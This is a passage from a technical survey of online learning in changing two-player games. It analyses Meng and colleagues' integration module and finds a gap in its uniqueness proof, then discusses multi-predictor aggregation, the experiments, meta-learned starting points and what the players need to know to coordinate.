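The first sum is the extra loss from combining the experts, and the second is the expert's own regret. This holds for every expert, so the learner does almost as well as the best of them. Meng and colleagues note that a single learner only needs to add a prediction-based expert to ADER and make the combining layer optimistic.

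In a game, the x-player's loss function is $f_t(\cdot, y_t)$, and $y_t$ is now a mixture too. Take $f(x, y) = xy$ with exact predictions, and suppose the joint step proposes the saddle point $(0, 0)$. If the y-player gives half its weight to ADER, which proposes 1, it plays $y = 0.5$. The x-player's proposal of $x = 0$ was a best response to $y = 0$, but against $y = 0.5$ its loss is $0.5$ higher than that of $x = -1$. The joint step's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes the opponent also follows the joint step.

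The weights have the same problem, because how much the x-player gains by putting more weight on one expert depends on how the y-player divides its own weight. If each player runs a separate combining layer, the two layers are independent learners in a game of their own, and each must predict losses that change whenever the other layer changes its weights.

### A two-by-two game between the experts

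Meng and colleagues call their solution the integration module. Each player has two experts. Write $(x^J_t, y^J_t)$ for the pair that the joint step proposes and $(x^A_t, y^A_t)$ for the ADER pair. The x-player puts weight $p_t$ on its joint-step expert and the y-player puts weight $q_t$ on its own, so they play

$$x_t = p_t x^J_t + (1-p_t)\, x^A_t, \qquad y_t = q_t y^J_t + (1-q_t)\, y^A_t.$$

The payoffs between the experts form a two-by-two matrix:

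$$M_t = \begin{pmatrix} f_t(x^J_t, y^J_t) & f_t(x^J_t, y^A_t) \\ f_t(x^A_t, y^J_t) & f_t(x^A_t, y^A_t) \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $N_t$ be the same matrix with the prediction $h_t$ in place of $f_t$. Choosing the weights is a matrix game in which each player has two actions, "trust the joint step" and "trust ADER". The players can use $N_t$ to predict this game and choose the weights with a joint step as well. Let $\mathbf p = (p, 1-p)$ and $\mathbf q = (q, 1-q)$ be the two weight vectors.

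ADER works as before and proposes its strategies before the round. The players then look for four quantities that satisfy these conditions together:

$$\begin{aligned}
x^J_t &\text{ minimises } q_t h_t(x, y^J_t) + (1-q_t) h_t(x, y^A_t) + B(x, \tilde x_t)/\eta_t, \\
y^J_t &\text{ maximises } p_t h_t(x^J_t, y) + (1-p_t) h_t(x^A_t, y) - B(y, \tilde y_t)/\gamma_t, \\
p_t &\text{ minimises } \mathbf p^\top N_t \mathbf q_t + D(\mathbf p \,\|\, \tilde{\mathbf p}_t)/\theta_t, \\
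q_t &\text{ maximises } \mathbf p_t^\top N_t \mathbf q - D(\mathbf q \,\|\, \tilde{\mathbf q}_t)/\kappa_t.
\end{aligned}$$

As before, $\tilde x_t$ and $\tilde y_t$ are anchors, $\eta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ are learning rates, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weights have their own anchors, $\tilde{\mathbf p}_t$ and $\tilde{\mathbf q}_t$, and learning rates, $\theta_t$ and $\kappa_t$.

The joint-step strategies depend on the weights, because each strategy must suit the opponent's whole mixture, and the weights in turn depend on these strategies, because they determine three of the four entries of $N_t$. The players therefore can't compute the experts' advice first and combine it afterwards, as a single learner would.

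The joint-step experts can also correct the ADER experts. Suppose that on $f(x, y) = xy$ both ADER strategies are $0.5$, both weights stay near one half, and the predictions are exact. With large learning rates $\eta_t$ and $\gamma_t$, both joint-step strategies move to about $-0.5$, so both players play about 0. Either pair of strategies would have a duality gap of 1 if played alone, but their mixture is close to the saddle point.

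After the round, the players see $f_t$ and update the four anchors separately. Each update has the same form as the corresponding condition, but uses the true payoffs instead of the predicted ones and holds the opponent's choices fixed.

Meng and colleagues keep every weight between $1/T$ and $1 - 1/T$. This limits the divergence to at most $\log T$, when it could otherwise become infinite if a player returned to an expert it had abandoned. If payoffs are at most $K$ in size, the limits on the weights add no more than $4K$ to the dynamic duality gap over the whole game.

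### Splitting the gap into three sums

The guarantee for good predictions uses the joint-step experts as the reference. Let $e_J = (1, 0)$ be the weight vector that puts everything on the joint step. The dynamic duality gap is then exactly

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t, v_t) - f_t(u_t, y_t)\big) = {}& \sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t, v_t) - \mathbf p_t^\top M_t e_J\big) \\
&+ \sum_{t=1}^T \big(\mathbf p_t^\top M_t e_J - e_J^\top M_t \mathbf q_t\big) \\
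&+ \sum_{t=1}^T \big(e_J^\top M_t \mathbf q_t - f_t(u_t, y_t)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The middle line is the dynamic duality gap of the weights in the two-by-two game, measured against always trusting the joint step. The outer lines measure how well the joint-step experts did against the opponent's mixture.

To bound the last line, define the x-player's loss against the y-player's two experts as

$$F_t(x) = q_t f_t(x, y^J_t) + (1-q_t) f_t(x, y^A_t).$$

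Then $e_J^\top M_t \mathbf q_t = F_t(x^J_t)$. The payoff is concave in $y$, so $f_t(u_t, y_t) \ge F_t(u_t)$, and the last line is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(F_t(x^J_t) - F_t(u_t)\big).$$

This is the ordinary dynamic regret of the joint-step expert on the losses $F_t$. The expert minimised the predicted version of $F_t$ plus a penalty, using the actual weight $q_t$ and the actual proposal $y^J_t$. Its anchor then minimised the true $F_t$ plus the same penalty. The regret argument for the joint step therefore still applies and gives the same bound, $\epsilon + 4\sum_t \rho(f_t, h_t)$. The path-length limit for this expert can be as large as any path on the strategy set, since ADER now provides the worst-case protection. The same argument for the y-player gives the same bound on the first line.

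The middle line is the simplest case of the joint step, with linear payoffs and a comparison that never moves. The error in predicting $M_t$ is at most $\rho(f_t, h_t)$, so the weights contribute at most $2\epsilon + 8\sum_t \rho(f_t, h_t) + 4K$. Adding the three lines gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t, v_t) - f_t(u_t, y_t)\big) \le 4\epsilon + 16\sum_{t=1}^T \rho(f_t, h_t) + 4K$$

for every comparison sequence, including the best responses. In a fixed game with payoffs between $-1$ and $1$, suppose the players predict zero in the first round and the last payoff after that. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the total gap is at most 20.4 for any $T$. The corresponding bound for the joint step alone is 8.2, so the extra protection raises the bound by a factor of about 2.5.

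The worst-case guarantee splits the same gap with ADER as the reference. Let $e_A = (0, 1)$. Now the sum is

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t, v_t) - f_t(u_t, y_t)\big) \le {}& \sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t, v_t) - f_t(x_t, y^A_t)\big) \\
&+ \sum_{t=1}^T \big(\mathbf p_t^\top M_t e_A - e_A^\top M_t \mathbf q_t\big) \\
&+ \sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x^A_t, y_t) - f_t(u_t, y_t)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

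This is an inequality because mixing can only help. Convexity gives $f_t(x_t, y^A_t) \le \mathbf p_t^\top M_t e_A$, and concavity gives $f_t(x^A_t, y_t) \ge e_A^\top M_t \mathbf q_t$.

The outer lines are the two ADER learners' dynamic regrets against the strategies the opponents actually played. ADER's guarantee holds against any opponent, so it still applies when $y_t$ depends on a complicated joint calculation. Together these lines are of order $\sqrt{(1+P_T)T}$, up to logarithms. If the players' best responses follow a shorter path than the comparison sequence, the length of that path can replace $P_T$, because no comparison sequence does better than the best responses. The middle line is of order at most $\sqrt{T\log T}$, however bad the predictions are, so the weights add only a logarithmic factor to the rate.

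Both decompositions describe the same play, so the gap is below the smaller of the two bounds. The joint solution matters most in the first decomposition. If $x^J_t$ had been the answer to $y^J_t$ alone, its regret on $F_t$ would include an error from the y-player's mixing. If the weights came from separate combining layers, the middle line would depend on how much the opponent's weights changed.

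The combination protects the x-player in the alternating game $f_t(x, y) = c_t x$. The last payoff is always the wrong prediction in this game, so the joint-step expert loses a penny in every round after the first. Suppose that $T = 10{,}000$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the x-player's ADER strategy stays near 0. In round 2, nearly all the weight is on the joint-step expert, and the x-player loses a penny. This error cuts the weights' learning rate from about 92 to 4.6 and moves their anchor to $1/T$, so the joint-step expert's weight in round 3 is only about 0.01. Over the whole game, the x-player loses about 6 pennies more than ADER does.

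### A gap in the uniqueness proof

The argument so far assumes that the four conditions have a common solution. Meng and colleagues state that there is always exactly one. They treat $x^J_t$, $y^J_t$, $p_t$ and $q_t$ as the moves of four players, each with its own cost, and stack the four derivatives into one operator $G$. They then use the Browder–Minty theorem, which guarantees a unique solution if $G$ is continuous and strongly monotone. With constant 1, strong monotonicity means

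$$\langle G(z) - G(z'),\, z - z'\rangle \ge \|z - z'\|^2 \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

The proof of this rests on each cost being strongly convex in its own player's variable, which isn't enough. The paper gives no other argument for the step. The examples below are new but short enough to check by hand.

Suppose two players minimise the costs

$$\tfrac12 x^2 + 3xy \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac12 y^2 + 3xy,$$

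with both variables between $-1$ and $1$. Each cost is strongly convex in its own player's variable, with constant 1. The operator is $G(x, y) = (x + 3y,\; y + 3x)$. Between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$, the left-hand side of the condition is $-4$, although it should be at least 2. The game also has three equilibria: $(0, 0)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$.

*Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank–Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2026) uses a general test for such cases. If the matrix of derivatives of $G$ has a negative determinant at an interior equilibrium, the game has more than one equilibrium. Here the determinant is $1 - 9 = -8$.

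Strong convexity describes how a player's cost curves as that player moves, while monotonicity also depends on how the players affect each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, the interactions have opposite signs and cancel, so the ordinary joint step has a unique solution. If the second cost above were $\frac12 y^2 - 3xy$, the monotonicity condition would hold exactly. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) states that every monotone game is concave, meaning that each player's payoff is concave in that player's own action, but not every concave game is monotone. J. B. Rosen's 1965 uniqueness theorem needs a stronger condition than concavity. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) notes that, with equal weights on the players, this condition is the same as strict monotonicity of the joint operator.

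### Does the special structure help?

The integration module isn't an arbitrary four-player game, so its structure might supply the missing property. It doesn't, even when the y-player has no influence. Take $h_t(x, y) = x$, and compare two points that differ only in the x-player's choices. At one, $x^J_t$ is $0.5$ higher and $p_t$ is $0.45$ instead of $0.55$. With half the squared distance as the penalty, the left-hand side of the monotonicity condition is about

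$$0.29 - 0.05\,\theta_t.$$

For $T = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first learning rate $\theta_1$ is about 92, so the result is about $-4.3$. The problem comes from the interaction between an expert's strategy and the weight on that expert. The x-player controls both, so no opposing term cancels this interaction. The solution is still unique in this case, because $x^J_t$ doesn't depend on the weights and it determines $p_t$.

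With other settings, uniqueness itself fails. Take $h_t(x, y) = xy$ on $[-1, 1]$, with half the squared distance as the penalty. Let the strategy anchors be $\tilde x_t = 1$ and $\tilde y_t = 0$, the ADER strategies $x^A_t = -0.05$ and $y^A_t = 1$, and the weight anchors $0.99$ for the x-player's joint-step expert and $0.25$ for the y-player's. The learning rates are $\eta_t = 0.9$, $\gamma_t = 100$, $\theta_t = 30$ and $\kappa_t = 1$. The four conditions then have at least two solutions:

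| | $x^J_t$ | $y^J_t$ | $p_t$ | $q_t$ | $x_t$ | $y_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 0.10 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Another solution | 0.58 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.47 |

Both solutions satisfy the conditions for the strategies, which reduce to $x^J_t = 1 - 0.9\,y_t$ and $y^J_t = 100\,x_t$, cut off at $-1$ and $1$. The two solutions arise from a feedback loop. When $y_t$ is higher, the x-player's joint-step strategy moves close to its ADER strategy. The predicted losses of the two experts become more alike, so weight returns to the joint-step expert, which raises $x_t$. The y-player then has a reason to raise $y_t$ further.

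The theorem puts no condition on the learning rates beyond being positive, so this example contradicts it as stated. But the algorithm's own rates make such a case unlikely. For predictions that are multiples of $xy$ on $[-1, 1]$, we can find how $x_t$ responds to $y_t$ by differentiating the x-player's conditions. If $x^J_t$ and $p_t$ are both away from their limits, then for $h_t = xy$ the slope is

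$$-p_t\big[\eta_t + \theta_t(1-p_t)(d - m)(d - 2m)\big],$$

where $d = \tilde x_t - x^A_t$ and $m = \eta_t y_t$. The product $(d-m)(d-2m)$ is never below $-d^2/8$, which is at least $-\frac12$. If $\eta_t \ge \theta_t/2$, then $x_t$ never rises with $y_t$. Similarly, if $\gamma_t \ge \kappa_t/2$, then $y_t$ never falls as $x_t$ rises. The two response curves can then cross only once, so the solution is unique.

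The algorithm sets $\eta_t$ in proportion to $T$ and $\theta_t$ in proportion to $\log T$, each divided by a total made up of $\epsilon$ and its own accumulated error. For $T = 10{,}000$, the condition $\eta_t \ge \theta_t/2$ fails only if the total for the strategies is more than about 8,700 times the total for the weights. With payoffs and predictions between $-1$ and $1$, setting $\epsilon = 5$ rules this out. That choice adds 20 to the bound for good predictions, compared with 0.4 at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The calculation covers only a small family of predictions and may not work for general convex-concave ones.

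### What the regret bounds actually need

The regret bounds hold even if the solution isn't unique. The proof uses only the fact that each of the four quantities is optimal given the other three, which is true at every solution, including both solutions in the two-solution example.

The bounds do need at least one solution to exist, and strong convexity in each player's own variable is enough for that. *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis, 2022) restates Rosen's other 1965 theorem, that every concave game has an equilibrium. The integration module meets the theorem's conditions because the strategy sets and the allowed weights are compact and convex, and each of the four costs is continuous and convex in its own player's variable.

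There is also a direct proof, which uses the map that replaces each of the four values with its best choice given the other three. Strong convexity makes each best choice unique, so the map is continuous. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself leaves some point unchanged, and here that point satisfies all four conditions. The dynamic duality gap bounds therefore still hold despite the error in the original proof, as long as the players can find a solution.

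Uniqueness matters more if the players compute their strategies separately. In the ordinary joint step, they can safely combine halves of different saddle points. Here, if the x-player uses its half of one solution in the table and the y-player uses its half of the other, they play about $(0.03, 0.47)$, a pair that neither solution gives. They can avoid this by running the same deterministic solver from the same starting point.

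### Finding a solution

Meng and colleagues take their solver from Nesterov and Scrimali (2006), in *Solving strongly monotone variational and quasi-variational inequalities*. It alternates between two kinds of steps based on $G$ and returns a weighted average of the points where it evaluated $G$. If $G$ is strongly monotone with constant 1 and changes at a rate of at most $L$, the error after $k$ steps is at most a constant times

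$$\Big(\frac{L}{L+1}\Big)^{k/2}.$$

This is linear convergence, meaning that each step reduces the bound by a fixed factor, not that the running time is linear in the size of the problem. Without strong monotonicity, the guarantee doesn't apply. In the two-player example with the $3xy$ terms, the solver goes to $(1, -1)$ if it starts at $(0.5, -0.5)$ and to $(-1, 1)$ if it starts at $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Both points are equilibria, but under strong monotonicity the solver would reach the same equilibrium from either start.

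A general argument from strong convexity alone is unlikely to restore the guarantee. Papadimitriou and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games where each player's payoff is a polynomial that is strongly concave in the player's own variables. If this kind of concavity implied strong monotonicity, the same solver would handle these games efficiently too. The integration module could still be easy to solve, since it has only four players and a particular structure, but a proof of fast convergence would have to use that structure.

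The players can't easily test for monotonicity before each round either. Leon and colleagues prove that the test is NP-hard in general for polynomial games, even if some player's payoff has only degree three in that player's own variables. Checking a proposed solution is much easier, because the players only have to test each of the four quantities with the others held fixed, and each test is a convex problem.

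Even where the solver's guarantee applies, the guaranteed convergence can be slow. The derivative of the weights' penalty changes at a rate of about $T$ near the limits $1/T$ and $1 - 1/T$, so $L$ is at least about $T$. For $T = 10{,}000$, the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in error only after about 46,000 steps, and the players must solve a new system every round. Meng and colleagues use one-dimensional strategies in their experiments and instead solve the system by successively reducing the search space.

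## Choosing among several predictors, and what the experiments show

A bound based on prediction error is only useful if some predictor suits the game, and players rarely know in advance which one will. Meng and colleagues therefore let players supply several predictors. The multi-predictor aggregator learns a weight for each and passes the combined prediction to the integration module.

### Where predictions come from

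Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012), in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, list the usual ways for a single learner to predict the next loss. It can use the last loss, the average of all past losses, or an average that gives older losses less weight. If the losses come in phases, as when stocks tend to rise in January, it can use the loss from one cycle earlier. It can also take the prediction from an outside source. They also ask how a learner can find the best of several such rules while using them, which is the aggregator's task.

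In a game, the players can apply the same rules to whole payoff functions. An average of past payoffs is still convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, so the joint step can use it. This isn't always true of the straight-line extrapolation $2f_{t-1} - f_{t-2}$, because subtracting a convex function can destroy convexity. (In matrix games the problem doesn't arise, since any combination of matrices is a matrix.)

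An outside model can be a neural network trained on similar games. In *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization*, Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues (2025) add such a network to regret matching, a rule that plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret so far. The network predicts the next round's regrets by adding a correction to the last ones, and the players choose strategies as if they had already seen the predicted regrets. As long as the predictions are bounded, the average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of at least $1/\sqrt T$, however poor the network is. Sychrovský and colleagues trained on runs of 32 rounds and tested on runs of 64. Their learned methods considerably outperformed the standard ones in variants of rock-paper-scissors and in the final betting round of poker. The network uses information from both players' decision points, so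 the players aren't fully independent.

### How the aggregator sets the weights

Suppose there are $d$ predictors, $h_t^1, \dots, h_t^d$, with weights $\xi_t^1, \dots, \xi_t^d$ that add up to 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Before the round, the aggregator passes on the mixture $h_t = \sum_k \xi_t^k h_t^k$.
2. After the players see $f_t$, it measures each predictor's error at the points that the algorithm visited,
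$$L_t^k = \max_{x,\,y}\big|f_t(x, y) - h_t^k(x, y)\big|,$$
where $x$ is one of $x^J_t$, $x^A_t$ and $\tilde x_{t+1}$, and $y$ is one of $y^J_t$, $y^A_t$ and $\tilde y_{t+1}$. These are the joint-step strategies, the ADER strategies and the new anchors.
3. It chooses the weights $\xi_{t+1}$ that minimise $\zeta_t \langle L_t, \xi\rangle + D(\xi\|\xi_t)$, with no weight allowed below $1/T$.

The last step is Hedge with a lower bound on the weights, which Meng and colleagues call clipped Hedge. Measuring errors at nine pairs of strategies is much easier than finding the largest error $\rho(f_t, h_t^k)$ over all pairs, and it is enough for the proof, which evaluates the mixture's error only at those nine pairs. At each of them, this error is at most the weighted average $\langle L_t, \xi_t\rangle$.

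The learning rate is

$$\zeta_t = \frac{\log T}{\epsilon + \sum_{\tau<t}\Delta_\tau}, \qquad \Delta_t = \langle L_t, \xi_t - \xi_{t+1}\rangle - \frac{1}{\zeta_t} D(\xi_{t+1}\|\xi_t).$$

It falls only when the weights move. This matters because Hedge's usual regret of order $\sqrt T$ would swamp the benefit of a perfect predictor. Here the extra error from not knowing the best predictor depends on how large the errors are. If no single error exceeds $R$, working out the constants in the proof gives, for every predictor $k$,

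$$\sum_{t=1}^T \langle L_t, \xi_t\rangle \;\le\; 2\sum_{t=1}^T L_t^k + 4R(1 + \log T) + 2(d-1)R + 2\epsilon.$$

The mixture's total error is therefore at most twice that of the best predictor, plus a term of order $\log T$. Substituting this into the integration module's bound gives Meng and colleagues' final theorem. Up to logarithmic factors, the dynamic duality gap is at most of order

$$\min\Big\{\min_k \sum_{t=1}^T \rho(f_t, h_t^k),\; \sqrt{(1+P_T)\,T}\Big\}.$$

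The alternating game $f_t(x, y) = c_t x$ shows how the weights change. Suppose the players use lags of 1 and 2, predict zero when there is no earlier round to copy, and set $T = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. In round 1 both predictors have an error of 1, so the weights stay equal. In round 2 the lag of 1 is off by 2 and the lag of 2 by 1. The learning rate is still about 92, so the weight on the lag of 1 drops to the floor of $1/10{,}000$. From round 3 on, the lag of 2 is exactly right. The weighted errors add up to about 4.5 over the whole game, and the floor accounts for about 2 of that. The total would be 2 for the lag of 2 alone and about 20,000 for the lag of 1 alone.

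The guaranteed constants are much larger. With four predictors, payoffs and predictions between $-1$ and $1$, and a million rounds, the terms that don't depend on the predictors' errors add up to about 131. The integration module multiplies this by 16, so the bound allows a total gap of about 2,100 even with a nearly perfect predictor. Players who knew which predictor to use had a bound of about 20 in a fixed game.

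The floor also keeps every predictor close enough to recover if the game changes, a benefit not stated in Meng and colleagues' theorem. If the best predictor changes $S$ times, the same proof works with $4R(1+\log T)$ replaced by $(S+2)^2R(1+\log T)$ and $2\epsilon$ by $2(S+1)\epsilon$. A game that switches from period 3 to period 7 halfway through can therefore have a total gap of order $\log T$.

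### Which periods a set of lags covers

A lag covers every period that divides it. Meng and colleagues use lags of 1, 3, 7 and 8 in their experiments. All four cover a fixed game. The lag of 3 also covers period 3, the lag of 7 covers period 7, and the lag of 8 covers periods 2, 4 and 8.

The four predictors don't cover periods 5 and 6. Take $f_t(x, y) = c_t x$ again, but let $c_t$ be $1$ in every fifth round and $-1$ in the other four. Each predictor is off by 2 in two rounds out of every five, so its errors add up to about 8,000 over 10,000 rounds. Changing the weights doesn't help, because whenever $c_t = 1$, all four predictors copy a round where it was $-1$, so every mixture makes the same mistake.

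The worst-case guarantee still applies, so the x-player does almost as well as the best fixed strategy, $x = 1$, which wins 6,000 pennies over the game. The shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. But predicting with a lag of 5 would have won almost all 10,000. The difference of about 4,000 pennies counts toward the total gap but not toward regret.

Using lags of 5, 6, 7 and 8 instead would have avoided this. These four lags cover every period from 1 to 8, because each number from 1 to 4 divides at least one of them. In a drifting game, though, a payoff from five rounds ago can be up to five times as far from the current payoff as the last round's is. Meng and Liu used lags of 4, 5 and 6 in their 2024 experiments, which cover every period up to 6.

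### A million rounds with a moving saddle point

Meng and colleagues test the full algorithm on

$$f_t(x, y) = \tfrac12(x - x_t^*)^2 - \tfrac12(y - y_t^*)^2 + (x - x_t^*)(y - y_t^*),$$

with both strategies between $-1$ and $1$. The saddle point $(x_t^*, y_t^*)$ moves, and nothing else changes. When the best responses are inside the strategy sets, the duality gap is simply the squared distance from the players to the saddle point.

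The baselines are Zhang and colleagues' algorithm and a pair of independent ADER learners. Each run lasts a million rounds. Meng and colleagues plot the dynamic duality gap per round, measured against three comparators: the fixed pair $(0, 0)$, the saddle point divided by $\log(1+t)$, and the best responses, which give the total gap.

| Saddle point | Result |
|---|---|
| Moves less and less over time | The modular algorithm's total gap approaches a constant, up to logarithms; the rivals' gaps approach order $\sqrt T$ |
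| Cycles among three branches | The modular algorithm does best, and only its total gap per round goes to zero |
| Cycles among seven branches, with a random position in each | The modular algorithm does best |
| Responds adversarially to the players | All three perform about equally |

A simple example reproduces the rivals' difficulty with three branches. Suppose the branches are evenly spaced points on a circle of radius $1/2$. Players who always move to the last saddle point have a duality gap of about 0.75 per round. Staying at the centre lowers it to 0.25, and copying the saddle point from three rounds ago lowers it to zero. With seven branches, even copying the saddle point from seven rounds ago is only approximately right, because the positions are random.

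In the adversarial case, after the players choose a point, the environment rotates it by a random angle centred on 180 degrees and places the saddle point in that direction, $1/2$ from the origin. Players very close to the origin have a gap of about 0.25, and moving further out raises it on average, so any algorithm has a total gap of roughly 250,000 or more. The similar results suggest that the extra components do little harm here, but they are a weak test of the worst-case guarantee because no algorithm could have done well.

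### How much of the gain comes from coordination

In the periodic cases, the modular algorithm has two advantages over its rivals. It coordinates the players, and it receives lags of 3 and 7, which match the numbers of branches. The rivals have neither advantage, so their failure doesn't show which one mattered. Meng and Liu's 2024 experiments separate the two better because they include joint methods with a single predictor. They used the same payoff formula, with strategies from $-4$ to $4$ and 100,000 rounds per game. All the joint methods converged when the saddle point slowed down. When it alternated between two branches, the joint method that used the last payoff as its prediction failed to converge, while the one with a lag of 4 converged. With three branches, only the mixture of lags 4, 5 and 6 converged, because it included the lag of 6. Joint computation was therefore not enough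 without a suitable prediction, but the experiments don't show whether it was necessary, because no independent learners received the lags.

The slowing saddle point is also an easier test than it looks, because the payoff's curvature already lets plain independent gradient steps of size $1/2$ follow a moving saddle point. In the 2024 version, the saddle point moves by about $(\log\log t)/t$ in round $t$. The squares of these movements have a finite sum, so the plain learners' total gap would stay bounded too. A pair of simple gradient learners, with or without optimism, would have been a more informative baseline than the two elaborate ones. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees cover only bilinear payoffs, so they don't apply to this test. The running-average method of Cai and colleagues could not have been tested here, because it needs linear payoffs and a fixed game.

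The tests also provide little evidence about larger problems. Narrowing a search range finds the joint solution when each player chooses a single number, but a matrix game with a hundred actions per player would need a different solver and would have no curvature.

### Similar games and better starting points

Players can also learn from earlier games without using them to predict payoffs. In *Meta-Learning in Games*, Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) consider a series of $G$ games, each fixed for $m$ rounds, where the players know when a new game begins. Each player runs optimistic gradient steps within a game and uses the earlier games only to choose its starting point. For each earlier game, it finds the fixed strategy that would have been best, and it starts the new game at the average of these strategies.

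This works because the regret bound for gradient steps depends on the squared distance from the starting point to the best fixed strategy. Let $V_x^2$ be the variance of the x-player's best fixed strategies across the games, meaning their average squared distance from their mean, and define $V_y^2$ in the same way. The duality gap of the average strategies, averaged over all the games, is then at most

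$$\frac{2L}{m}\big(V_x^2 + V_y^2\big) + \frac{8L(1 + \log G)}{mG}\big(D_X^2 + D_Y^2\big),$$

where $L$ limits how strongly one player's strategy affects the other's payoffs, and $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the diameters of the strategy sets. The second term disappears as the number of games grows. If every player's best strategies lie within 0.1 of their mean, the first term is at most $0.04L/m$. Starting each game at a distance of 1 from the best strategies would give $4L/m$, a hundred times as much. Harris and colleagues also prove that for some distributions over games, the expected sum of regrets per game is at least about half of $V_x^2 + V_y^2$, so the dependence on variance is unavoidable.

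One weakness is that a player's best fixed strategy depends on how the opponent played. Harris and colleagues therefore give a second version that starts from the average of past Nash equilibria. Once there are many games, reaching a gap of order $\varepsilon$ then takes about $2V^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds per game, where $V^2$ is the variance of the equilibria.

Harris and colleagues ran much larger experiments than Meng and colleagues. They used two endgames that Libratus, a poker program, played against top professionals. The larger one has more than 16,000 decision points per player. They made 200 versions of each endgame by changing the players' chip stacks, and ran 1,000 rounds on each. Learned starting points reduced the average gap by up to a factor of ten. When the stacks grew steadily from game to game, the best start was the final strategy from the previous game. When the stacks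 varied randomly or alternated between small and large, the average of past best strategies did better. This resembles the choice between lags, since a start from two games ago might have suited the alternating stacks even better, but Harris and colleagues didn't test one.

Harris and colleagues describe their results as complementary to those of Zhang and colleagues, whose games can change in any round. They expect an algorithm built for arbitrary changes to do worse in their own setting because it doesn't use the known boundaries between games.

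Starting points also differ from payoff predictions in that they mainly save computation. Players who see the whole payoff function after the first round of a new game could solve it and play its equilibrium from the second round on, so a better start would improve play in only one round. But solving the game takes the most computation, and even the smaller poker endgame has about 15 million nonzero payoffs. A good starting point shortens that work, and each player can compute one by averaging its own past strategies, without a joint step.

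## What coordination requires: information, computation and a cooperative opponent

The joint step has the best guarantee on the total gap in stable and predictable games, but it requires the most from the players. The table compares the main types of update in matrix games by order of growth, omitting logarithms except where growth is only logarithmic.

| Update | Each player sees | Players agree on | Work per round | Total gap in a fixed game | Own regret if the opponent departs |
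|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Own payoffs | Nothing | One step | Up to $T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Optimistic | Own payoffs | Type of rule, and step limits unless the steps adapt | One step | $\sqrt T$ with gradient steps, $\log T$ with running averages | $\sqrt T$ with adaptive steps |
| Alternating | Own payoffs | Whose turn it is | One step every other round | Up to $T$ | Constant alternating regret under the best rule, if the turns continue |
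| Two-layer | Own payoffs | The algorithm | About $\log T$ steps, plus a weight for each action | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Joint | All of $f_t$ | Predictor, starting points, learning rates, solver | One minimax problem | Constant | $\sqrt T$ with small path limits |

All players except the joint players see the same information, so in a fixed game only the last improvement, from $\log T$ to a constant, comes with extra information.

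### Coordinating without messages

The players can take a joint step without a central computer or any communication before each round if both see all of $f_t$ and both strategies after each round. The joint problem for round $t$ depends only on the prediction $h_t$, the two anchors and the two learning rates. If both players have the same values for these, each can solve the whole problem alone and play its own half of the solution. After the round, each player can update both anchors and both rates, so they start the next round with the same values.

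Before the game, the players must agree on the predictor, the starting anchors and the constants in the learning rates. The ordinary joint step needs no tie-breaking rule, but the version that mixes in ADER also requires the players to share a solver and its starting point.

While both players follow the plan, neither needs to see the other's strategies, because each has already computed them. Seeing them matters when one of them departs from the plan.

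### Seeing only one's own payoffs

Meng and colleagues leave open what happens when the x-player sees only $f_t(\cdot, y_t)$ and the y-player sees only $f_t(x_t, \cdot)$. The x-player can still update its own anchor, which depends only on its own losses, but it can't update its copy of the y-player's anchor or use $f_t$ as the next prediction.

The x-player can't necessarily learn the game by playing more rounds. In matching pennies the payoff is $-ab$, so the x-player's losses depend only on the y-player's lean $b$. If the payoff were $ab$ and the y-player leaned the other way, the x-player would see exactly the same losses. It could play forever without finding out which face is the y-player's best reply to heads. If it also saw $b$, one round with $b \ne 0$ would be enough to find out. In a larger fixed game, the x-player can work out the whole matrix once it knows $n$ linearly independent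 strategies the y-player has used and its own losses against each.

Meng and colleagues list two challenges in this setting, which are to keep the worst-case guarantee and to lower the gap further by adapting to each player's history. The worst-case guarantee looks easier to get than the bound based on prediction error, since two independent ADER learners already achieve it, each using only its own losses.

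Suppose both players have ten actions, payoffs lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the matrix changes every 1,000 rounds. Players who see each round's matrix and play its equilibrium in the next round have a positive gap only in the first round after each change, and that gap is at most 2. For independent learners who play running averages and restart them after each change, the bound on the total gap is about 81 per change. These learners would also need to know when to restart. Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the missing information increases the gap by this much.

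### Learning from one payoff at a time

There is firmer evidence that information matters in fixed games with bandit feedback, where each player draws an action and sees only one noisy payoff. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove a limit on how fast the players' current strategies can approach equilibrium if neither sees the other's actions. Their proof uses the game

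$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 - \varepsilon & 1/3 + \varepsilon \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix},$$

where each entry is the probability that the x-player loses 1 instead of 0. The y-player's equilibrium strategy is a fair coin for every $\varepsilon$, but the x-player's depends on $\varepsilon$, which it doesn't know. If the y-player chooses the first column with probability $1/2 + \delta$, the x-player's two actions have expected losses of

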